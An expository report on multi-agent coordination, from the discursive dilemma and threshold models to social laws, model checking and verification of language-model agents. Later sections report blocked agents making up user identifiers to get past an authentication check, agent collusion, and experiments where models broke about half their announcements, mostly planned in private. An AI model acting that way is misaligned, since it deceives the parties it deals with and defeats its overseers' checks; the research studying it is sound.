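The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's answers are consistent. If the dispatcher counts only the last column, the van stays. If the dispatcher counts the votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, the van goes, although two of the three agents oppose sending it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, generalised it and called it the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, the employees of an employee-owned company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different one of these claims, so all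 three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each claim has a two-to-one majority, so a group that reasoned from the majority view on each claim would make the sacrifice even though every member opposes it.

The votes can take place months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes constrain that decision whether or not a majority likes the result. A group that sets its strategy one vote at a time can be bound by its earlier votes in the same way.

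List and Pettit proved that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members who judge at least two independent claims, the combined claim that both are true, and its denial. It assumes that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every claim or its denial), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the claims they accept). No voting rule can then meet all of these conditions:

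- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

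The vote on the bridge proves this for three members. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the rule can depend only on the number of supporters. "The bridge is open", "the van is under the limit" and "these are not both true" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold. It must then also accept that the bridge is open, which is one of the claims it did not accept.

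We can extend the example to any larger odd number of members by adding agents in pairs, one who answers yes to everything and one who answers no. Each pair adds one supporter and one opponent to each of the three claims, so the majorities stay the same. In a group with an even number of members, the members can split equally over whether both conditions hold, so the rule has to accept both answers or neither.

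Avoiding this problem always means giving up one of the conditions. A group can give up universal domain if its members' views are similar enough. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose judgments are consistent, so the majority's judgments are consistent too. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, suggests that expert panels may be more alike in this way than large electorates, and that discussion may help, but no rule can guarantee this similarity.

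A group can solve the problem by giving up anonymity, but if it keeps the other conditions, it must have a dictator, a member whose judgments always become the group's. List reports this result from a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees. A group that wants to keep its balance of power would have to give up a different condition.

It could give up completeness and accept a claim only when a large enough majority supports it. For the bridge, any threshold above two thirds prevents contradictions. But among three agents that means unanimity, so the agents in the table would reach no verdict on anything, and the parcels would have to wait. List points out that such a rule lets small minorities veto any judgment.

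List considers it most promising to relax systematicity, for example by voting on the conditions and deducing the conclusion. But whoever decides which claims count as conditions can influence the result. Voters can also gain by lying. Agent C believes that the van is under the limit but opposes sending it. If C falsely votes that the van is too heavy, a majority agrees and the van stays. List and Franz Dietrich proved that a rule is safe from this kind of manipulation if and only if the group decides each claim separately and extra support for a claim never counts against it. The deduction rule fails the first requirement, so its security depends on voters being honest.

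The theorem shows that some combinations of votes cause trouble, but not how often they occur. A group with a single yes-or-no question can safely use majority voting. The risk grows as a group takes on connected questions about which its members disagree in different ways.

### Waiting for others

Agents can also affect one another without voting. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make them, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter assumed that people are rational, so the threshold is the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks.

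In his main example, 100 people are standing in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins them, and eventually all 100 take part. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter.

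The average threshold has moved from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Both reports would be wrong about what the people wanted, because most people in either crowd would join a large riot but never start one.

The general model needs only one function. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by step *t*. Then:

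*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *r* = *F*(*r*). This is a mean-field model, in which each agent reacts to the total and not to particular individuals. Granovetter used it to show that large jumps do not depend on his artificial list of thresholds. He gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just above that value, the number jumps to nearly 100.

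A forecaster who knows the whole city's thresholds can still be wrong about a particular crowd. Suppose thresholds from 0 to 99 per cent are equally common in the city, and 100 people gather at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that the crowd contains no instigator (someone with a threshold of 0), and a 14 per cent chance that it contains exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent. So just over half of such crowds produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

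Friendships also affect whether someone joins a riot. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent who sees 48 people rioting and 52 standing by stays out. But if 15 of the rioters and five of the bystanders are the person's friends, and each friend counts double, the weighted count is 63 to 57 and the person joins.

### Stable intentions that leave everyone worse off

The people in Granovetter's model react to what others have already done. Agents can also plan around what others intend to do, even if they share no goal. In *Intentions in Equilibrium*, Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge give the example of Alice, who dislikes football and decides to visit friends because Bob intends to watch a match at home. Theories of joint intention barely apply here, because Alice and Bob have no common goal or shared plan.

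In the model, each agent has beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent's benefit is the value it places on what everyone's intentions would bring about, minus the cost of its own actions. A set of intentions is stable if no agent could increase its benefit by changing its own intentions while the others kept theirs. Grant and colleagues prove that the stable sets are exactly the Nash equilibria, the standard notion of stability in game theory, of a game in which each agent chooses its intentions.

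For example, Alice and Bob each want to park near the office. Parking there is worth 100 to each of them, minus 10 for the effort of using the easier space or 25 for the harder one. If they ignore each other, both head for the easier space. There are two stable sets of intentions, one with Alice in the easier space and Bob in the harder one, and one with the spaces swapped. The model does not determine which set they will adopt.

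Stability is no guarantee of a good result. Suppose two firms take turns to load first at the depot, which is worth 50 a day to each. A firm can instead send its van to queue before dawn, at a cost of 30. If only one firm does this, it always loads first, which is worth 100, and the other gets nothing. If both do it, they end up sharing first place again but still pay for the early start. Each cell gives North's daily benefit, then South's:

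| | South keeps to turns | South queues early |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps to turns** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| **North queues early** | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

North and South each gain by queueing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore queue and get 20 each, although both would prefer the 50 they had before. This outcome is stable because a firm that went back to taking turns on its own would get nothing. Each firm intends to load sooner, but the result is a pointless race that neither intends. A binding agreement or a social law (a rule imposed on all the agents) could restore the turns.

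The ring road has a similar problem. At the stable split, with fifteen vans on the ring road and five on the back streets, every trip lasts 25 minutes. If only seven vans took the ring road, their trips would last 17 minutes and the other thirteen would still last 25. If the agents took equal turns on the ring road, each would average 22.2 minutes. This arrangement is unstable, because on any given day an agent assigned to the back streets could shorten its trip by switching to the ring road.

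False beliefs can also keep agents in a bad outcome, even when their goals are compatible. In another example from Grant and colleagues, Bob works for Alice but is ill, and Alice would like a holiday if Bob can staff the office. Bob can take an antibiotic that works or a cheaper homeopathic remedy that he wrongly believes works. In the stable outcome, Bob takes the remedy and stays ill, so Alice stays at work. By the paper's numbers, Bob ends up with −10 instead of the 80 the antibiotic would have given him, and Alice gets 150 instead of a possible 180. Telling Bob the truth would fix this, but that solution isn't available to the two firms at the depot, because they already know everything in their table.

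A two-by-two table can represent a crowd as a two-player game, with each person playing against everyone else, but Granovetter objects that this works only if all the people have the same preferences. The table is still a fair model of two similar firms, and it proves that each can pursue its own goals competently without getting the result it intends.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argues more generally that a social order among agents can be stable even if it doesn't benefit its members and they don't understand it. They only have to keep behaving in ways that reproduce it. A new agent at the depot might learn by trial and error that vans arriving before dawn load sooner. Without knowing that the firms once took turns, it would join the queue and give every other agent a reason to keep queueing. The queue's persistence shows only that no single agent gains by leaving,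 not that the queue serves a purpose.

### Learning that never settles

Some groups have no stable set of intentions. Grant and colleagues describe a case where Alice wants to go to the pub unless Bob will be there, while Bob wants to go only if Alice will. If they take turns reconsidering, they never settle. Alice decides to go, so Bob does too. Alice then decides to stay at home, so Bob does too, and Alice decides to go again.

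Agents can also fail to settle when a stable arrangement exists. Let *x* be the share of vans on the ring road, and suppose the fleet is large enough for *x* to take any value. The ring road takes 10 + 20*x* minutes and the back streets take 25, so the two are equal when *x* is 75 per cent. Each day the agents look at yesterday's times and shift towards the faster route. For every minute by which the ring road was slower, they divide the odds of choosing it by a number *c*. For every minute by which it was faster, they multiply the odds by *c*. In symbols, with *x*′ for the next day's share:

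*x*′ / (1 − *x*′) = [*x* / (1 − *x*)] × *c*^(15 − 20*x*)

Agents react more strongly when *c* is larger. If *c* is 1.2 and half the vans start on the ring road, the share gets close to 75 per cent within a few days and stays there. If *c* is 2, the agents overshoot, and the fleet eventually alternates between about 95 per cent on the ring road one day and 55 per cent the next. The average trip is then almost a minute longer than if the fleet had settled.

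If *c* is 4, the path becomes chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate. Here are two fleets that follow exactly the same rule and start one percentage point apart:

| Day | Fleet 1 on the ring road | Fleet 2 on the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 47% | 77% |
| 6 | 100% | 66% |
| 7 | 68% | 96% |
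| 8 | 93% | 7% |

This model has no randomness. Every agent wants the same thing every day, has accurate information about yesterday, and adjusts in the right direction. Yet a forecaster who misjudged the first day by one point would be completely wrong by the eighth. More accurate measurement would postpone the failure, but the remaining error would grow in the same way.

### How hard prediction can get

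Prediction can be difficult even with perfect information. Suppose each agent in a long row has a lamp that shows one of a few colours. Every second, each agent resets its lamp by a fixed rule based only on its own colour and its neighbours'. An observer knows all the rules and the starting colours, and wants to know whether the lamps will ever all turn red.

The observer can run the system and watch. This takes little memory, because the observer stores only the current pattern and a count of the steps. But it can take a very long time. Even with only two colours, 100 lamps have more than 10³⁰ patterns, and the system might pass through a large part of them before it repeats.

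No quick method is known that always forecasts whether all the lamps will turn red. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. It is this hard because the row of agents can itself be a computer. Each lamp stores one cell of the computer's memory, and each agent's rule changes the cell as the computer would. The designer can arrange for all the lamps to turn red only if the computation ends with the answer "yes". A quick way to forecast the lamps would therefore also be a quick way to answer every question that a computer with that much memory can answer. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, though nobody has proved that it is impossible.

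It can also be hard to check whether a given set of intentions is stable. Grant and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-complete, roughly as hard as confirming that a large logical puzzle has no solution. Finding out whether any stable set exists appears to be harder still. These results hold even though the model lets agents carry out logical deductions instantly. In practice, recognising that a system is stable is also difficult because an agent has to know what all the others believe.

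### From worst cases to ordinary ones

A hardness result of this kind means that no fast method is likely to work for every system of a certain type. A particular fleet, or even most fleets, may still be easy to predict. Grant and colleagues find that checking stability becomes easy when each agent has at most one intention, or when the number of options per agent has a fixed limit. A delivery agent choosing between two routes is well within such a limit.

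Granovetter's crowd is also easy to predict. Nobody who joins ever leaves, so the process must stop within 100 steps, and anyone who knows the thresholds can work out the result by hand. The riot is hard to forecast only because nobody knows the thresholds precisely enough, so a better forecast requires better data, whereas predicting the lamps requires more computing time. A sequence of patterns can be long and still be predictable. Twenty lamps that count upwards in binary take more than a million steps to repeat, but an observer who recognises the counting can name the pattern at any step.

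Predictability also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Fromm, in *Ten Questions about Emergence*, argues that one can often foresee roughly what kinds of collective pattern a complex system will produce, but not exactly when they will appear. The chaotic fleet is an extreme case, because its long-run average is exactly predictable. Under the updating rule, the log-odds change each day in proportion to the gap between 75 per cent and that day's share on the ring road. The log-odds stay bounded because the rule always pushes them back, so over a long period the gaps must cancel out and the average share approaches 75 per cent. A highway engineer could therefore estimate the year's wear on the tarmac, even though a dispatcher could not say which road to avoid next Tuesday.

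Riots show the same difference between single events and rates. Granovetter supposes that every gathering in a city has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot. Nobody can predict which gathering will turn into one, but a city with ten gatherings has a 65 per cent chance of at least one large riot.

Randomness in individual behaviour can even make a group more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, noticed that Granovetter's people never make mistakes about their own thresholds. They replaced the strict threshold with a probability of taking part:

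*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

Here *T* is a person's threshold, *L* is the percentage of the group already taking part, and *m* sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, someone whose threshold is ten points above the current level has about a 12 per cent chance of joining anyway. Macy and Evtushenko also let people drop out after joining.

They then simulated random groups of 100 at Granovetter's tipping point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With strict thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached almost full participation and the rest failed, so the average result was a poor predictor of what any one group would do. With the small amount of randomness, every group approached full participation within about 25 steps, and groups of 1,000 did so in about ten. A gap in the thresholds no longer stopped the process, because someone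 eventually acted before their threshold was reached.

Groups of ten, however, remained almost as unpredictable as before, because they are more likely to have large gaps and have fewer people who might bridge them. Strict thresholds reliably produce no action in groups with too few instigators. Randomness made the outcome harder to predict in some of these groups, because a chance action sometimes set off a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko also assume that people err independently. Twenty delivery agents running on the same language model might all make the same mistake at once, in which case errors would not average out in a larger fleet.

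A forecaster can probably predict the behaviour of a large group well if its members err independently and react moderately to one another, and the group is not near a tipping point. The forecaster still needs to know how the members react to one another. An agent's threshold for joining in is rarely visible from outside, but an experimenter can measure its response function by showing it different numbers of others taking part and recording how often it joins in.

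## What rules, institutions and formal verification can guarantee

A designer who cannot predict what a group will do may still be able to rule out some outcomes. For example, if all drivers keep to the right, they will not meet head-on, wherever they are going. Such guarantees are proofs, and most of the difficulty is in checking whether a real system meets their assumptions.

### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) developed this idea for robots, building on earlier work by Tennenholtz and Yoram Moses. A social law restricts what each robot may do, so that the others can rely on it, and leaves everything else to the robot's own programmer. This is meant to avoid two extremes. In one, a single programmer writes the software for every robot and has to revise it whenever a robot joins or leaves. In the other, many programmers work independently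 and let the robots negotiate whenever their paths cross, which might be at every step.

Their main example is a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. Robots move one cell at a time, and two robots in the same cell have collided. Under the simplest law, every robot keeps moving along one fixed loop through all the cells. On a four-by-four grid, the loop visits the cells in this order and then returns to cell 1:

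| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 4** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| **Row 3** | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | 16 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| **Row 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All the robots advance by one cell at every step, so robots that start in different cells never meet, even if they have no sensors. Each robot can reach any cell within 15 steps, but moving from cell 15 to the adjacent cell 14 takes all 15. On a grid *n* cells wide, the longest trip takes *n*² − 1 steps.

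A more flexible law lets the robots plan their own routes. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the floor, with neighbouring lanes running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction has priority. Inside the blocks between the lanes, robots follow a prescribed path to avoid blocking one another. The law works if robots can sense others in neighbouring cells and if there are few robots compared with the width of the grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no robots collide and that a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* steps, where *n* is the grid's width in cells, plus an amount that becomes proportionally smaller as the grid grows. On a grid 1,000 cells wide, a trip of 1,000 steps would take roughly 3,000, compared with up to 999,999 on the loop.

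A law can also be too strict. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also prevent robots from reaching their destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore start from a list of important states, such as the places a robot may need to visit. They call a law useful if an agent in any of these states always has a lawful plan for reaching any other important state, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

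Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed law quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a problem in which an agent must pass through a row of gates. Several actions can open each gate, but an action works only if the law forbids its opposite. Any law that lets the agent through also gives a solution to the puzzle, so a quick way of finding laws would solve all such puzzles quickly.

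Finding the law becomes easy if each state allows few actions, only a few states are important, and the plans that connect them are short and always pass through the same states. It becomes hard again if, for example, the plans can be long. Finding the law is also easy if an agent's state divides into a few simple components, such as position and arm angle, and only a few laws affect each one. In any case, the designer has to find the law only once, before deployment.

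These proofs assume that every agent obeys the rules, and Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how much damage a rogue agent could do. If one robot on the loop stops, it will cause a collision because the robots behind it cannot see it.

### Preventing violations and punishing them

Designers can make violations of a rule impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or leave them possible and attach a sanction. At the depot, a barrier that opens only for the van whose turn it is would regiment the rule about turns, while a fine for jumping the queue would be a sanction. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes the difference using a model of every path a system could take. Regimentation removes the paths that contain violations, while a sanction keeps them and attaches a penalty to the violations.

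Whether a sanction works depends on what the agents want and what the monitor can detect. In the earlier example of two firms that queue before dawn, queueing early gained a firm 20 a day whatever the other firm did. If a camera catches every early start, any fine above 20 makes queueing early unprofitable. If it catches only one in four, the fine has to be above 80. If it also wrongly fines a punctual firm one day in twenty, the fine has to be above 100, because punctual firms now risk being fined too. None of these fines will deter an agent that does not care about money.

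Sanctions are still often necessary. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, and describes work that combines several monitors to detect violations no single monitor could. Sanctions can also be rewards. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a model that stores the norms and sanctions separately from a history of which sanctions were applied and what happened next. With such a history, the depot could check whether its fines were reducing the queue.

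Regimentation gives the stronger guarantee, but it also prevents violations that everyone would accept. Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that a norm's importance becomes apparent when people decide to break it. Their example is someone who speeds to the hospital because their partner is about to give birth. The depot's barrier would stop even a van carrying urgent medicine. It therefore makes sense to regiment only the rules that nobody should ever break.

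A rule in a language model's prompt is neither regimentation nor a sanction, because the agent can ignore it without consequence. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between agents in simulated markets, therefore treats a written ban and a system of penalties as separate conditions. In the penalty condition, each agent receives a notice every round with its current status, such as "under review", and advice on how to return to good standing.

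### Rules about making rules

Anyone who can change the rules can undo these guarantees. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) distinguishes between limits on which rules an institution *should* make and limits on how it *can* make them. It builds both from statements of the form "A counts as B in context C", an idea from Searle. For example, a piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union, and a vote in parliament counts as a change in the law.

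Suppose the three courier firms have a charter that guarantees them equal turns at the loading bay and makes a new loading rule valid only if two of the three vote for it. If the largest firm's agent posts a new rule without a vote, the old one stays in force, because posting a rule does not count as changing it. But suppose the largest firm, the only one with electric vans, persuades a small firm to vote for letting electric vans load first. The new rule is valid, even though it breaches the charter's guarantee of equal turns. The voting requirement is thus a kind of regimentation, because rule-makers cannot change a rule without meeting it, but they can still violate the charter's limits on what the rules contain.

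King's software looks for such breaches by working out what the lower-level rules require in particular situations and checking the results against the higher-level rules. It then searches for the smallest changes that would remove each breach, to stay close to what the rule-makers intended. One of his case studies has the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights at the top, a data retention directive below it, and a set of regulations below that.

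Finding a breach protects the balance of power only if somebody can act on it. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno (2018) point out that the architecture of a multi-agent system already allocates powers, duties and opportunities to contest decisions. They have since revised the chapter to cover agents built on language models. At the depot, an operator who can edit every agent's instructions can change the loading rules without a vote, even if the charter requires one.

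### What a model checker does

A model checker is a program that determines whether a system meets a requirement on every path it could take. The designer describes the system's possible states and the steps between them, and writes the requirement in a formal language.

Suppose each van is away, waiting or loading, and its agent follows the rule "enter the bay only if it is empty". With two vans, a model checker will find a path on which both are waiting, both agents see an empty bay, and both vans enter at once. Each agent has followed its rule, so a designer who checked the agents one at a time would miss the problem. If the designer adds a rule that van 1 goes first whenever both are waiting, the vans no longer enter together, but the model checker finds a path on which van 2 waits forever because van 1 keeps coming back.

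Two vans with three possible states each have nine combined states, and twenty such vans have about 3.5 billion. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, report that the better model checkers can handle around 10¹⁵ states or more. Fifteen vans with ten possible states each reach that number.

### What a coalition can force

To verify a balance of power, a designer has to express what agents are able to bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) was invented for this. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩*φ* means that the agents in coalition *A* have a strategy that makes *φ* true whatever everyone else does. ATL also has symbols for time, including G for "always" and F for "eventually". If *L* is the largest firm's agents and *s* means "a small firm's van loads first", the depot might require:

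¬⟨⟨*L*⟩⟩ G ¬*s*

The requirement is that the largest firm must not be able to keep the small firms out of first place forever. It can fail even if the largest firm does not intend to shut anyone out, because it concerns only what the firm could do. This makes it a good test of the balance of power, since a software update can quickly change an agent's intentions.

What agents can guarantee also depends on what they know. Suppose a gate has two lanes, one of them blocked, and an agent cannot see which. The van could get through the open lane, but the agent does not know which lane to choose. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a strategy to choose the same action whenever the agent cannot tell two histories apart. An agent with a memory can still get through by trying the left lane and then, if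 that is blocked, the right. Without a memory, it would keep trying the left lane because the gate would look the same each time.

However, *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can always determine what a coalition can force if its members see only part of the system and remember everything they have seen. The proof turns any computer program into a system with an ATL question whose answer depends on whether the program runs forever. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so none can answer every such ATL question.

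Verification becomes possible again under certain restrictions:

- **Limited memory.** Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, shows that an algorithm exists if strategies can use only a fixed amount of memory. If their memory has to be finite but has no fixed limit, the problem is undecidable for three or more players.
- **Ranked information.** Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, allow unlimited memory if the agents' observations form a hierarchy, as when a dispatcher sees everything a driver sees.
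- **Shared information.** Belardinelli and colleagues allow unlimited memory if anything an outsider tells one member of a coalition also reaches all the others. They used this class to model an attack in which an insider secretly helps an outsider to pass an identity check.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so its memory is also limited unless it stores notes elsewhere. Vester's result might therefore apply in principle, but there are far too many possible texts for any model checker to explore.

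### Any number of agents

The depot also wants its guarantees to still hold if it buys another van. Checking fleets of 20, 21 and 22 vans proves nothing about a fleet of 23, and no algorithm can determine for every system whether a requirement holds at all sizes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 paper identifies a class of systems for which an algorithm can do this, made up of identical agents that act either one at a time or all together. For these systems they can calculate a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking a single system of that size shows whether the requirement holds at every size. The requirement must not mention the "next" step, because a formula that did could be used to count the agents, which would make the problem undecidable again.

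Kouvaros and Lomuscio also applied verification to emergence in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), where they call a property emergent if every swarm above a certain size has it. Their method first calculates a critical size such that either all swarms at least that large have the property or none do. It then checks one swarm of that size to find out which. They used the method on the Beta algorithm, a set of simple rules meant to gather robots into a cluster, to check whether every robot knows that it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. On a five-by-five arena the critical size was 16, and a swarm of that size lacked the property, so every larger swarm lacks it too. Simulations could not have proved this, because they can only test a finite number of swarm sizes.

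Security requires a guarantee that holds despite faults. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied a similar set of rules, the Alpha algorithm. They let some robots get stuck in one direction, miss their neighbours or fail to switch between kinds of movement, and checked whether each working robot would keep regaining contact with the group. The guarantee held for swarms of any size with one faulty robot in four, but failed with one in three. Because a model checker checks every possible timing of the faults, a malicious robot limited to these faults could not break the guarantee, but the proof does not cover a robot that sends false messages.

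In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano found that the verification problem is also undecidable in general when an unknown number of agents behave probabilistically. Their procedure solves only some cases. This seriously limits what can be verified about agents built on language models, which can respond differently to the same message.

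### Applying these tools to language models

Dignum and Dignum argue that agents built on language models need the explicit intentions, protocols and institutions that researchers developed for earlier multi-agent systems. An agent with an explicit goal and a defined set of acceptable routes would stop searching for a flight at the right point and would not book a trip from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome.

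Their example for protocols is a user who wants to avoid a visitor and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. If the question is in ordinary language, the host's agent might take it as a request to find out and ask the visitor, explaining who wants to know and why. A protocol could prevent this by using separate message types for "tell me if you already know" and "find out for me". Explicit norms and roles would also help an agent recognise when it should question an order.

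An agent need not act on its verified intentions. Even if a model checker proves that the plans in the vans' intention stores never conflict, a language model that chooses the actual route can still send its van somewhere else. Dignum and Dignum say that language models are hard to specify and that nobody can guarantee their outputs. They suggest starting with a traditional agent and using a language model only for particular tasks, with the traditional agent checking the results. This solves the problem for any action the traditional agent controls, but it gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

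The AgentVerify system takes a similar approach to verification. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) explains that the system treats the language model as an oracle that could give any answer, within a finite set of states defined by the surrounding software. If no answer can lead to a violation, the guarantee holds for any language model, even a deceptive one. But the guarantee covers only what that software controls, so a proof could show that no payment goes out without a person's approval, but not that the agent told that person the truth.

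*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents built on language models. One tool it covers, AgentProof, checks the graph of steps that a group of agents will follow. The check took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, and found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a requirement for human approval. AgentProof works only if the designer fixes the workflow in advance, but most deployed agents decide what to do as they go. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds.

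Someone also has to translate the requirement into formal language. In one test that Dantas and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote planning problems in valid formal notation 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may well do better, but mistranslation is particularly dangerous because the model checker will then give a valid proof of a different requirement from the one intended.

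The review also contains conflicting evidence on regimentation. A system called Agent-C prevents a language model from generating actions that break rules about their order, and steers it to a permitted action instead. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and slightly improved its performance on the tasks. In another study, software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents found other unsafe routes, such as making up user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The results may differ because Agent-C guides the agent to a permitted action, while blocking alone leaves the agent to find one. Each result comes from a single study, so this explanation is tentative.

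Most of this work concerns one agent at a time, and Dantas and colleagues warn that checks on single agents cannot detect collusion or cascades of failures, just as separate checks missed the collision at the loading bay. Some recent projects look at interaction. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* compares records of several agents' actions with a formal contract, which could reveal, for example, that one agent had overwritten another's update. *Lean4Agent* (2026) models workflows in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and verifies them before deployment under stated assumptions.

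*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no earlier work that used ATL-style verification to check whether language models follow a negotiation protocol. It uses a lighter method, checking concrete rules about messages during the negotiation. Such a check could stop a courier firm's agent from quoting a price outside an agreed range, but it could not rule out two firms' agents forming a cartel using only permitted prices.

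## Experiments on whether AI agents keep their stated intentions

An agent's announcement helps a group coordinate only if it reliably predicts what the agent will do. The designer of a BDI program can build in that reliability, but researchers have to measure it in an agent built on a language model. In 2026, several teams did so by comparing what agents planned, announced or promised with what they then did.

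### Announcements in games

Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first made a private plan. The agents then made public announcements one after another, and acted after seeing all of them. They were free to act differently from what they had announced. After acting, each agent learned what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. It saw these ratings again before making its next plan.

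In one of the six games, five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish is worth $5 to the diner and costs $2, while an expensive one is worth $10 and costs $8. Choosing the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it. But if all five order it, each gains a net $2, compared with $3 if all five order the cheap one.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets are the shares of those breaches that were already in the agents' private plans.

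| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing in a lake that overfishing destroys | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering for a job that only one agent has to do | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
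| Paying into a shared fund | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Working on a project that rewards only the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Overall, the agents broke about half of their announcements, and they had already planned 79% of these breaches. No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Llama had the widest range of any single model, from 10% to 99%. Shi and colleagues report a range of 0% to 98.6% for the same model, but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's.

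The design may have made planned breaches more common. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two could differ, and each agent saw its plan again just before it acted. Even so, GPT planned hardly any of its breaches in the volunteering game, where it usually announced what it had planned and then did something else after seeing the other agents' announcements.

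Breaking an announcement is not always harmful. In the restaurant game, the GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned $2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned $2.99. A forecaster who reversed every Llama announcement would have been right 98% of the time. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, therefore classifies each deviation by its effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group's.

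Agents that announced their intentions honestly did not always cooperate. In the restaurant game, the Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second, but they still ordered the expensive dish and had only started announcing that they would. In the shared-fund game, the GPT agents became almost perfectly honest while their average payoff fell to 5.03, barely above the 5 that everyone gets if nobody contributes.

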